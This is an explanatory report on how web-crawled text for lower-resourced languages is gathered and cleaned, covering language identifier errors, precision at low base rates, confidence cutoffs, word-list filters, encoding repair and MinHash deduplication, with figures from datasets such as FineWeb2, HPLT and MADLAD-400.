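# Web-crawled training data for lower-resourced languages: quality problems and the weight of religious text

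## How a web crawl becomes training text, and what changes when a language has little of it

Web-crawled training data is text that programs download in bulk from public web pages. Developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current translation systems. A language model learns vocabulary, grammar and much general knowledge from statistical patterns in that text. English has billions of web pages, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few. Pages collected for one of these languages may be in a different language, garbled, machine-translated, or part of a Bible translation.

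A corpus is a collection of text for training or study. In multilingual work, the word usually means one language's part of a larger dataset. Researchers measure its size in documents (mostly one web page each), words, or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model takes in one at a time.

A lower-resourced language has much less usable digital text than English or Mandarin. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) also count models, research papers and funding as resources, and they prefer "lower" to "low" because the difference is one of degree. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well resourced a language is. Tigrinya has over nine million speakers, yet Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's open database, held only 539 names in the language when Lignos and colleagues checked, and half of those were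 in the Latin alphabet instead of the Ge'ez script that Tigrinya uses. Inuktitut, with 35,000 to 40,000 speakers in the Canadian Arctic, has a substantial amount of translated government text but few datasets for any task other than translation.

### From web page to training text

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an online article in Asturian, a language of northern Spain that closely resembles Spanish. The article's route into a language model starts with a crawler, a program that requests web pages and stores what the servers return. Most dataset builders use the output of Common Crawl rather than running their own crawler. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that maintains a free public repository of crawled data (*A Monolingual Approach to Contextualized Word Embeddings for Mid-Resource Languages*, 2020). It adds a snapshot of over two billion pages each month (El-Kishky, Chaudhary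 and colleagues, *CCAligned*, 2019). The snapshots overlap heavily. When El-Kishky and colleagues pooled 68 of them and kept one copy per web address, the number of documents fell from 169.4 billion to 29.6 billion.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages and gives the size of the data at several of them. Burchell and colleagues started with 4.5 petabytes (4,500 terabytes) of material from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a digital library that also crawls the web. At this point the Asturian article is still in HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page. An extraction program keeps the main text and removes the HTML and the boilerplate, such as menus, cookie notices and copyright lines. Burchell and colleagues also dropped pages whose code showed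 signs of an automatic translation tool. After extraction they had 62 terabytes, about one seventy-fifth of the original volume.

A language identifier then guesses which language the text is in and gives a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Burchell and colleagues discarded every document that scored below 0.5. Cutoffs vary even for German, which is well supplied with text. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which compares several German web datasets, reports a cutoff of 0.82 for one and roughly 0.4 for another, though the second averages its scores over pages. For the Asturian article, a wrong guess matters more than a strict cutoff. If the identifier labels it as Spanish, it goes into the Spanish corpus and the Asturian corpus loses a document. If the identifier has no label for Asturian, the article is either dropped or filed under another language, as *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues,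 2025) points out for unsupported languages generally.

HPLT removes near-duplicates next. A news aggregator may republish an article under a different headline, so software looks for groups of almost identical documents and keeps one from each. The usual method, MinHash, reduces every document to a short numerical fingerprint, which lets a computer find likely matches among billions of documents without comparing every pair in full. Many builders leave this computationally intensive step until last. Penedo and colleagues moved it ahead of their quality filters so that the output of each filtering experiment would be the finished data.

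Quality filters are mostly rules of thumb. Burchell and colleagues removed documents under 500 characters, documents that averaged fewer than five words per segment, pages from a list of adult sites, and anything that scored poorly on a combined quality measure. A notice of 60 or 70 words fails the first test even if it is well written. Cleaning reduced their deduplicated text from 21 terabytes to 15. Such rules are often based on English conventions. The English dataset C4 kept only lines that ended in an English punctuation mark. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, had to drop that rule when they extended C4 to other languages, many of which end sentences differently. They instead required at least three lines of 200 characters or more.

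The remaining text is used for training. In pretraining, a model learns from the whole body of text by predicting words that the training program hides from it. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as answering questions. Crawled text is used for pretraining, and a model tends to take on the text's domain, meaning its subject and kind of source, such as news, scripture or shopping. (A website's address is also called a "domain", so this report uses "web domain" for that meaning.) A domain mismatch occurs when a model trained on one domain has to work in another.

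Researchers test whether a processing step helps by running an ablation. They train two models that differ only in whether their training text went through the step, then compare them on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. Penedo and colleagues tested their pipeline this way, with a separate model for each language so that one language could not influence the result for another.

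### Counting a language identifier's mistakes

An invented example illustrates three measures that recur in this field. A crawl holds 100 pages in Asturian and 100,000 in other languages. The language identifier labels 180 pages as Asturian, of which 90 are Asturian and 90 are Spanish.

Precision is the share of pages labelled as a language that are in that language (90 out of 180, or 50%). Recall is the share of the language's pages that the identifier finds (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of pages in other languages that wrongly receive the label (90 out of 100,000, or 0.09%). Contamination is the share of a language's corpus that is in another language. It equals 100% minus precision, so it is also 50% here.

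A language identifier with a false positive rate of 0.09% would probably make no false matches on a test set of 100 Asturian pages and 100 others. On the web, however, pages in other languages far outnumber those in Asturian. Penedo and colleagues say this imbalance is why real precision for small languages is often far below the figure from a balanced test. They report that when a small language has a large close relative, pages in the larger language sometimes make up more than 90% of the smaller one's corpus.

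### The datasets and their newer releases

Most crawled text is monolingual, meaning it has no translation attached. Parallel text, which consists of sentences matched with their translations, is the traditional training material for translation systems. Schwenk, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) note in *WikiMatrix* that it is much scarcer than monolingual text, especially when neither language is English. Their dataset, also called WikiMatrix, contains 135 million sentence pairs in 1,620 language pairs, which they found by searching Wikipedia in 85 languages for sentences with the same meaning. CCAligned pairs whole web pages, 392 million of them in 8,144 language pairs, by looking for addresses that are identical after removing a language marker such as "en" or "fr".

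The monolingual collections differ mainly in how many languages they try to cover.

- OSCAR is a series of corpora from Common Crawl, first released in 2019; Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, describe the version that moved from labelling single lines to labelling whole documents.
- mC4 is the multilingual successor to C4, which Xue and colleagues at Google built from 71 monthly crawls in 101 languages.
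- MADLAD-400, by Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, has about 3 trillion tokens in 419 languages, each of which its builders sampled by eye.
- GlotCC, by Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, aims at minority languages and has 1,275 language-script pairs (one language in one writing system), against 152 languages in OSCAR's version 23.01.
- HPLT comes from a European academic consortium and, in version 2, offers monolingual text in 193 language varieties and 380 million parallel sentence pairs.
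- FineWeb2, led by the company Hugging Face, draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 and covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but not English, which has its own dataset, FineWeb.

HPLT has since released a third version, which it announced as having 29 billion documents in 198 language-script combinations. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30 trillion tokens, nearly half of them in languages other than English, and plans to enlarge the collection further in 2026. Another newer collection, FinePDFs, consists entirely of PDF files from Common Crawl. *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers used the Italian part of FinePDFs, reports that the collection has 475 million documents in 1,733 languages and about 3 trillion tokens. *RefinedGAW*, from October 2026, still uses FineWeb2, HPLT 3.0 and FinePDFs as reference datasets. HPLT 3.0 added a great deal of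 text but hardly any languages, so someone working on a language outside the two hundred with the most text still depends largely on FineWeb2, FinePDFs and GlotCC.

### When the whole corpus is a few hundred pages

A dataset can cover more than a thousand languages and still have little text in many of them. In FineWeb2, Russian has 699 million documents, but 642 of the 1,868 language-script pairs, about a third, have 100 or fewer. Only 474 pairs have over 1,000 documents, and 203 of those have at least 10,000. GlotCC, which Kargaran and colleagues built from a much smaller slice of Common Crawl, has a median of 14 documents per label.

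In a corpus that small, a single mistake can affect much of the text. The 90 stray Spanish pages in the invented example would make up half of the Asturian corpus, but they would be undetectable among the hundreds of millions of English documents in a typical dataset. Real samples show a similar contrast. Fluent readers who checked pages from HPLT 3.0 for Oepen and colleagues judged that 0 to 1% of the pages labelled English were in the wrong language, compared with 19 to 31% of those labelled Asturian, where the wrong language was often Spanish. Audits have found some corpora unusable. Many of the smallest are mostly scripture, which gives them a high religious share, the proportion of documents or words that comes from religious sources.

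Multilingual training can then magnify the errors in a small corpus. Sampling each language in proportion to its text would give a model very little of the smaller languages, so developers sample them more often. Xue and colleagues drew examples from a language *L* with a probability proportional to |*L*|^0.3, where |*L*| is the number of examples in that language. If one language has one ten-thousandth as much text as another, proportional sampling draws one example from it for every 10,000 from the larger language, while an exponent of 0.3 draws one for about every 16. Each page of the smaller corpus, including any errors, is therefore used about 630 times as often as each page of the larger one. Xue and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise, because a model trained too heavily on a small corpus starts to overfit, learning the particular pages rather than the language.

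Stricter cleaning can remove most of the text available in a lower-resourced language. In MADLAD-400, the filters cut the total number of documents roughly in half, from 7.8 to 4.0 billion, which matters little for English, but the median language went from 27,000 documents to 1,700. Changing how documents are labelled can also shrink a corpus. After Abadji and colleagues began to assign one language to each document, OSCAR's corpus of Alemannic German fell from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes, because an Alemannic passage on a mostly German page now counted as German. Minimum sizes exclude some languages entirely. Xue and colleagues admitted only languages with at least 10,000 pages, a threshold that 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 entries would meet.

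Dataset builders disagree about what to do with the remainder. Kudugunta and colleagues left out 79 of their 498 candidate languages, including any with 20 documents or fewer, arguing that publishing tiny or nonsensical corpora creates a false impression of how multilingual a dataset is. Penedo and colleagues published theirs, hoping they would be of some use, and also released the unfiltered text so that others could apply gentler rules. Publishing gives researchers who know the language more options, but it leaves the checking to users who may not know it.

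Checking is hard because many languages lack the necessary tools and benchmarks. Many filters need text split into words, which takes a program that knows the language's conventions. For languages without such a program, Penedo and colleagues used one made for a related language. They tried 197 candidate benchmarks across nine languages and found 84 that gave a reliable signal early in training. Their final comparison with other datasets covered 14 languages. The case for the pipeline in the other 1,800 or so languages rests on its having worked in those 14, nearly all of which have far more text.

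People who can read the language are the scarcest resource. Oepen and colleagues found native or fluent checkers for 23 of HPLT 3.0's nearly 200 languages. For MADLAD-400, two of the builders looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They divided the work partly by which scripts each could read, and searched the web for clues when they could not tell what they were looking at. Lignos and colleagues argue that speakers should take part from the start of a dataset's creation. For example, a Tigrinya speaker they consulted confirmed that, of the Tigrinya names in Wikidata, only those in Ge'ez script should count as valid.

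## Identifying which pages are in the language

A language identifier has to label billions of pages using little compute, so most dataset builders use small statistical programs that classify text by short sequences of letters. These programs score well on clean test sentences, but on a web crawl they can produce a corpus in which about 95% of the sentences are in the wrong language.

### Guessing a language from letter sequences

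A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters. The word "essay" contains two four-letter n-grams, "essa" and "ssay". Every language has its own frequent sequences. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, the five most common four-letter sequences are "atti", "anii", "akka", "eess" and "essa", based on the training text used in *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020).

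The older method is to count. From sample text in each language, the program estimates how often every sequence occurs, calculates how probable a new sentence would be in each language, and picks the language with the highest probability. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, trace this approach to 1994. Most current identifiers instead follow the design of fastText, a text classifier from 2017. FastText turns each word and n-gram into a list of numbers that it has learned in training, and combines these into one list for the whole text. For each language, it then computes a score *s* as a weighted sum of the numbers in that list. A last step, called softmax, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

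share of language *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The identifier picks the label with the largest share and reports that share as its confidence score. Because the shares always add up to 1, every input gets a label, including text in a language the identifier does not cover and strings that are not language. A confidence of 0.9 means only that one label fits much better than the others on the list.

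The two identifiers behind the largest open collections both have this design. OpenLID, which the HPLT consortium developed, has about 200 labels, and GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, has almost 1,900. Heavier neural networks are slower. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports the speeds of several identifiers on a desktop-class Apple chip. GlotLID labelled 3,127 samples a second. AfroLID, a transformer (the type of network that chatbots use), labelled 66, though it would run faster on specialised hardware.

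### What rarity does to precision

To build a web corpus in a thousand languages, Caswell and colleagues at Google trained n-gram identifiers on up to 1,629 languages. The median language had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97.9%. They then ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8%, over about 100 billion pages. They labelled each sentence separately and kept only those whose label matched the most common label in the document. Speakers of the language, or of a close relative, judged samples of the result in 17 languages, and in the median language only 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

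Much of this collapse is arithmetic. If *x* is the language's share of the web, *r* the identifier's recall and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all pages that are in the language and are labelled as such. The second term in the denominator is the share that are wrongly given that label. Caswell and colleagues give an example with 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language, so *x* is one in ten million. An identifier with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01% finds 9,900 of those pages, but it also wrongly labels about 10 million others. Its precision is 9,900 divided by roughly 10,009,900, or just under 0.1%. On a balanced test set, the same identifier would have a precision of at least 99%.

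The formula also gives the false positive rate a builder would need to reach a given precision. Precision is 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so *f* = *xr* / (1 − *x*), which here is about one in ten million. For 90% precision, *f* must be nine times lower, about one in 90 million. Better recall cannot raise precision enough to avoid this requirement, because *r* is already close to its maximum of 1.

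Measured rates are much higher than this. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined several test sets covering 1,351 languages and found an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID, the better of the two identifiers that cover so many. That rate, six in 100,000, is some 600 times too high for the example. Ordinary tests are also too small to confirm that a rate is low enough. FLORES+, for example, a standard set of professionally translated sentences, has about 1,000 sentences in each of some 220 languages.

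An average also hides large differences between languages. The most important measure is the rate at which an identifier mislabels English, Russian and other languages common on the web, and Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting it separately. For Divehi, the language of the Maldives, which has its own script, 98.8% of crawled sentences were correct without any filtering. Results are much worse for a language that looks like English in writing.

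### How identifiers go wrong on real pages

Nigerian Pidgin is the clearest case of overlap between languages. Casual Pidgin is easy to tell from English because it has words such as "wetin" ("what") that English lacks, but in formal writing whole sentences can be identical, such as "Born August 28, 1991". The crawl's Pidgin corpus picked up English product descriptions. Some text has no single correct label. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases, includes sentences that are valid in both Czech and Slovak, and reports that OpenLID and GlotLID assigned over 90% of them to Czech. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that when a Norwegian speaker relabelled a test set in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, 40% of the samples were also valid in Bokmål, the other form. They argue for test and training data that allow several labels per text.

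Identifiers also mislabel text when its language or script is missing from their training data. Most of the Uyghur text in the Google crawl was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had labels for both languages but had been trained on them only in Cyrillic, so it gave the Arabic-script text the closest label it had, Uyghur. Similarly, the version of OpenLID used for HPLT 3.0, a much more recent dataset, had been trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also often write in the Latin alphabet. Half of HPLT 3.0's Bosnian corpus turned out to be Latin-script Serbian. The label for Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, became what Fedorova and colleagues call a "trash bin" for all sorts of text the identifier could not place, including some in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language for which OpenLID had no label.

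Errors also occur between unrelated languages, such as English and Oromo. A letter sequence that is slightly more typical of one language than of others can outweigh the rest of a page if it occurs often enough. Half of the sentences in the crawled Oromo corpus contained the English word "essay" at least three times, because pages advertising essay-writing services repeat "essa" so often that their total score tips towards Oromo. Long runs of one letter, as in a comment that consists of "MEEEEEE", can have the same effect.

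Some people put spaces between letters for effect, l i k e t h i s. This breaks up every familiar letter sequence, so the identifier assigns whatever label suits isolated letters. Using simple pattern searches, Caswell and colleagues estimated that spaced-out text made up 72% of the corpus for Lambadi, an Indian language. Most of it was really Telugu, and most of the text labeled Chechen was spaced-out Russian. They found the same problem in OSCAR, whose Neapolitan corpus at the time had 61 sentences, none in Neapolitan.

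Badly decoded text produced some of the worst results. A PDF whose fonts do not map properly to standard characters comes out as strings of accented letters, which made up 91% of the corpus for Varhadi, spoken in western India. Leftover HTML code made up 93% of the corpus for Dimli, from eastern Turkey. Identifiers tended to assign each kind of junk to a particular small language. They can also make mistakes when a language has its own script. Some Cherokee characters resemble Latin capitals, and people use them to decorate English posts. An identifier that relies on script will label those posts as Cherokee.

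Mistakes in the identifiers' training text add to the problem. Penedo and colleagues noticed that 2 terabytes of text had been labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers, though the whole of FineWeb2 is only 20 terabytes. Most of the supposed Dagbani was English and German. A filter that required common Dagbani words removed very little of it, because the word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia and contained many English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles across, intending to translate them later. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed over 99% of the text labelled as Dagbani. Identifiers are often trained on the same Wikipedias, so the copied articles may also explain why English text was given that label.

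Short text is hard to identify with any method that depends on counting. GlotLID, for example, labelled a line of football tags naming Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo. Training on isolated words as well as sentences helps. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports that an identifier trained this way, covering 125 languages in Latin script, scored 0.14 higher than GlotLID in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on inputs of six to ten characters.

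### Word lists and stronger identifiers

Caswell and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One was to check each sentence against a list of words. The simpler version keeps a sentence if at least 20% of its words appear in a list of known words for the language, typically about 15,000 of them. This removes the essay pages, which contain hardly any Oromo words. It doesn't filter English out of the Nigerian Pidgin data, because most English words are also Pidgin words. The second version therefore keeps a sentence only if it contains at least one word from a short list of distinctive words. A word ranks high on that list if it is frequent in the language, occurs in few other languages, and is rare in a sample of 7 million random web sentences. The last condition penalises words shared with English far more than words shared with another rare language.

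The other remedy was a better identifier. The team trained a transformer to label languages and, at the same time, to model the noisy text that the first crawl had collected, so that web text was no longer foreign to it. The results, as percentages of sentences in the right language, varied widely:

| Language | No filter | Known words | Distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
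| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of 17 languages | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |
| Median share of crawl removed | 0 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 82.6 |

The transformer worked best for languages easily confused with a more widely used relative, such as Bhojpuri, which resembles Hindi. Word lists worked best for filtering out text misidentified because of chance n-gram matches or decorative scripts. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is related to both Portuguese, a widespread language, and Papiamentu, which the identifier did not cover.

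The amount of genuine text lost to filtering is harder to determine. Caswell and colleagues measured recall only on clean test sentences, where the transformer kept 98.7% in the median language, but their other figures imply heavier losses on web text. The unfiltered corpus for Ahirani, a language of western India, was 49.1% Ahirani. The transformer kept 13.4% of that corpus, and 96.4% of what it kept was Ahirani. Multiplying the last two figures shows that the Ahirani it kept made up 12.9% of the original corpus, so the filter discarded about three-quarters of the real Ahirani. The same calculation for Kinyarwanda gives a loss of about 5%. These estimates are rough because they come from samples of around 100 sentences, but they show that a filter can discard much more genuine text from the web than its recall on clean sentences would suggest.

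The team filtered the final dataset with a loose word list and then with the transformer. For languages outside the 100 with the most data, the transformer cut the median corpus from 970,000 sentences to 100,000.

### Setting the confidence cutoff

Raising the minimum confidence score is the easiest way to make an identifier stricter, and many datasets use the same cutoff for all languages. The mC4 dataset, for example, requires 0.7. A single cutoff treats languages unequally. If a page's language has close relatives, the identifier divides its confidence between it and them, so a correct label may get a modest score. A correct label for a language unlike any other usually scores near 1, so a score of 0.7 there is reason to doubt the label.

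Penedo and colleagues looked for the best confidence cutoff in nine languages. For each language, they trained a series of models on 30 billion tokens each, with a different cutoff for each model, and compared average benchmark scores on a scale where guessing earns zero. Arabic did best with a cutoff around 0.9, which removed about 5% of the documents. But half of the documents labelled Swahili had a confidence below 0.19. The Swahili model scored 8.8% without a cutoff, 10.9% with a cutoff of 0.3, which removed 64.2% of the documents, and 11.6% with a cutoff of 0.544, which removed 70%.

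The team then looked for a rule that would give similar cutoffs without training models for every language, and settled on

cutoff = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The formula uses the median and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the confidence scores of all documents with that label. A language with a median of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would get a cutoff of 0.65. The outer terms keep the cutoff between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili the formula hit the lower limit, so FineWeb2 uses 0.3. The formula's value fell within or next to the best-scoring range in seven of the nine languages, all except Chinese and Hindi.

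The Swahili gain is probably real, since the three strictest cutoffs all scored higher than every looser one. The exact figures are less reliable. Removing 5% of the documents raised the score to 9.7%, but removing 10% brought it back down to 8.7%, so differences of about a point may be chance.

A confidence cutoff removes only low-scoring errors. HPLT 3.0 required a score of at least 0.5, but its Ligurian corpus still contained a lot of text that wasn't Ligurian. When none of the identifier's labels is correct for a text, a wrong label can still score far higher than the others.

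### Distinctive words and page addresses

FineWeb2 therefore adds a later filter for smaller languages, which reuses the distinctive-word idea from 2020. Using GlotLID's training corpus, Penedo and colleagues divided each word's occurrences in one language by its occurrences in all languages. Words with a ratio of at least 0.85 went on that language's list. To estimate contamination, they sampled 10,000 documents per language and counted how many contained no listed word. Most of the 1,900 languages had an estimated rate near zero, but about a third had a rate above 10%. In those languages, the filter removed every document without a listed word.

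For English-based pidgins, the word lists were so short that the filter also removed good pages. The team therefore also checked page addresses. The filter keeps a Nigerian Pidgin page without a listed word if its address contains a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or "nigeria", the language code "pcm", or the ending for Nigerian websites. This kept pages from the BBC's Pidgin service and the Pidgin Wikipedia. Terms as broad as "nigeria" will also let in some ordinary English from Nigerian sites.

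To check the filter, native speakers labelled 2,000 random documents each from the corpora for Gilaki (spoken in northern Iran), Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Corpus | Correct documents in the sample | Correct documents kept | Wrong documents kept | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 42 | 40 | 107 | 2.1% | 27.2% |
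| Bavarian | 1,389 | 1,358 | 73 | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 35 | 31 | 718 | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The filter removed very little genuine text, at most 4 documents out of 35. It made the Bavarian corpus usable, but nearly three-quarters of the remaining Gilaki documents and 96% of the Moroccan Arabic ones were still in another language. Penedo and colleagues attribute the Moroccan result to GlotLID's training data, which represents the language poorly. The filter's word lists came from the same data, so they had the same weakness. Requiring several listed words per document would remove more errors, but the team judged that this would need tuning by hand for each language and could remove more good text. Results for three languages are weak evidence of how the filter performs on the other 600 or so it affects, and Gilaki was among those with the highest estimated contamination.

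### New labels and second opinions

Some errors can be fixed by adding a label that the identifier lacks. For the third version of OpenLID, Fedorova and colleagues added Serbian in Latin script and a label for text that is not language, such as code and broken characters. On a set of Twitter accounts from the region, the share of non-Bosnian accounts labelled Bosnian fell from 80% to 23%, but the new version recognised only 31% of the Serbian accounts.

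A builder can also run two language identifiers and keep a text only when they agree. This removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, because they tend to mislabel the same texts. On sentences from parliamentary debates, OpenLID-v3 wrongly labelled 13% of the non-Croatian sentences as Croatian, and GlotLID 24%. Requiring agreement still left 11%, whereas unrelated errors would have left about 3%, the product of the two rates.

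Requiring two identifiers to agree also discards more text in some languages than in others. In a test on three languages of northern Italy, the rule raised precision from 97.6% with GlotLID alone to 98.5%, but lowered recall from 75% to 69%. Nearly all of the loss was in Venetian, where 45% of samples were discarded, while Ligurian and Friulian kept about as many as before. On the Twitter accounts, the two identifiers never agreed on a correct label, so the rule would have emptied all three corpora. HPLT's fourth version uses this rule, which makes it safer than HPLT 3.0 for precision but riskier for languages on which the identifiers often disagree, as they do on Venetian.

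Meister and colleagues developed a different identification method, UniLID, which estimates how probable word fragments are in each language. For a new text, it finds the most probable split into fragments under each language, then picks the language under which the text is most probable. Adding a language does not require retraining the others. UniLID reached 69% accuracy with five labelled samples per language and 93% with 50. It was no better than fastText on misspelled or otherwise distorted text, and it did worse when the distortion was heavy.

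### Accuracy on web text in 2026

In 2020, Caswell and colleagues pointed out that no large, noisy test set of real web text existed. CommonLID, which the Common Crawl Foundation and its partners built with over eighty volunteer annotators, partly fills that gap. For each of three language identifiers, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues took up to 1,000 documents per language from each of two Common Crawl snapshots, and they added documents from MADLAD-400. Native speakers chose their language and highlighted the lines written in it. After removing very short lines and stray English, the team had 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

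The table gives F1 in percent for four of the eight identifiers tested, with FLORES+ for comparison. The first two columns of scores count only the languages an identifier covers. The last column counts all 109 languages, with a zero for each one the identifier lacks.

| Identifier | Clean text (FLORES+), covered languages | Web text (CommonLID), covered languages | Web text, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
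| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 (96 languages) | 60.4 |
| fastText (Meta's 218-language version) | 92.2 | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |

The other four scored between 43.5% and 66.2% on the web languages they cover. All eight did worse on web text than on clean text, by 5 to 28 points, and GlotLID's 28-point drop was among the largest. The two tests contain different languages, so these gaps do not measure the effect of web text alone. CLD2, a 2013 Google program trained on web pages, dropped only 8.5 points, but it covers mostly larger languages. GlotLID scored 91.6% and CLD2 84.7% on the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, with all test sets combined.

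Most of CommonLID's weaknesses make identifiers look better than they are. Its documents were selected using existing identifiers, so pages that none of them recognises are missing. English accounts for 7% of the lines, compared with about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl by Penedo and colleagues' count, so precision for a rare language will be lower in an actual crawl than in the test. The averages are also somewhat unreliable because they weight every variety equally, even though 31 varieties have no more than 100 lines and four of those have only one. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator before the final cleaning, although just 2.3% of those had real disagreements.

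No fair test exists yet for the rarest languages. For most of them, GlotLID's training text came from Bible translations, so a high score on Bible text is weak evidence of accuracy, and the same training biases it towards religious pages when it sorts a crawl. General-purpose chatbots did not overcome the shortage of training text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried four OpenAI models. The best, GPT-5, came close to GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8% against GlotLID's 93.5%) but fell well behind on 1,351 languages (70.3% against 90.0%), and it used vastly more computing power.

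*MixLID* (October 2026) compares several identifiers, including OpenLID-v3, CommonLingua and ConLID, which are newer than the original CommonLID test and were not part of it. An average over a hundred languages is also a weak guide to any one of them. Somali, with about 25 million speakers, is not in CommonLID. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, wrote a test of 200 lines, 40 of them Somali. An older fastText model that many datasets have relied on found 3 of the 40. GlotLID mislabelled 11 as unrelated African languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. Langdetect, the oldest of the three programs, had the best F1, 88% against GlotLID's 83%. With so few lines, the difference between langdetect and GlotLID could be chance, but the test was large enough to rule out the fastText model for Somali.

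## Removing duplicates, broken text and junk

Text in the right language can still be garbled, copied from another page, or little more than menus and keyword lists. Dataset builders repair some of it and discard the rest, mostly with rules that researchers developed on English text. In other languages, the same rules can delete good pages and miss bad ones.

### Repairing garbled characters

In many scripts of South and Southeast Asia, each consonant letter has a built-in vowel. Writers cancel that vowel by attaching a small mark, the virama, to the consonant. Kudugunta and colleagues found web text in which a stray space had separated the virama from its letter, breaking the word in two. They deleted every space directly before a virama in text from 40 languages. A word cannot begin with a virama, so deleting these spaces should do little harm.

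Burmese needed a second repair because much of the Burmese text on the web uses Zawgyi, a non-standard encoding that assigns characters to different code numbers from Unicode, the international standard. A Zawgyi page looks scrambled unless it is displayed in a Zawgyi font. If a corpus contains both encodings, the same word appears as two different character sequences. Kudugunta and colleagues ran an open-source detector over their Burmese and Mon text and converted every document with more than a 50% probability of being in Zawgyi.

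Languages written in the Latin alphabet have encoding damage too. A program that reads a file with the wrong character table turns an apostrophe or an accented letter into a string of symbols. Dahir ran ftfy, a tool that reverses such errors, over the Somali part of HPLT's second version, and the tool changed at least one character in 56% of the documents. That includes documents with a single damaged apostrophe, so the figure is a poor measure of how much text was unreadable.

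Repairing broken text works best before language identification and deduplication, because language identifiers mislabel garbled text and a deduplication program may not recognise a damaged copy of an intact page.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. The program computes a short code from each document's text and discards any document whose code has already come up. Near-copies need MinHash, which builds and compares its fingerprints as follows:

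1. Split each document into overlapping runs of words. In runs of five, "the council met again on Tuesday" gives "the council met again on" and "council met again on Tuesday".
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Identical documents have a similarity of 1.
3. Use a hash function to turn every run into an arbitrary-looking number, and keep only the lowest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their similarity.
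4. Repeat this with many hash functions. The list of lowest numbers is the document's fingerprint.
5. Cut each fingerprint into bands of a few numbers, and treat two documents as possible duplicates if they match on every number in at least one band. A computer can find these matches by sorting.
6. Merge the linked documents into groups and keep one from each.

For two documents with similarity *s*, and *b* bands of *r* numbers each, the probability of a match is

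1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

FineWeb2 uses 14 bands of eight numbers, which gives a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8 a 92% chance of matching and a pair with a similarity of 0.5 a 5% chance. For Somali, Dahir used 16 bands of four, which catches practically every pair at 0.8 but also 64% of pairs at 0.5. Dahir therefore calculated the exact similarity of each matched pair and counted only those at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

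Finding near-copies by comparing runs of words requires a program that can tell where words end. Thai and Khmer writers put no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would treat whole phrases as single words. Changing one word would then alter a large part of the document, and many near-copies would go undetected. For languages without a word-splitting program, Penedo and colleagues used a language family tree to choose one from a related language. They assigned each program to the branch above its language, then to any languages under that branch that lacked one. If a branch had several candidates, they used the program for the language with the most data. Sicilian and Neapolitan, for example, get the Italian program. The team did not test how well the borrowed programs split words in each of the hundreds of languages that depend on them.

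Published corpora can still contain many duplicates. HPLT removes near-duplicates, yet Dahir found that 17% of the documents in HPLT's cleaned Somali text were exact copies of others when capitals and spacing were ignored. Of the remaining documents, 11% were near-duplicates.

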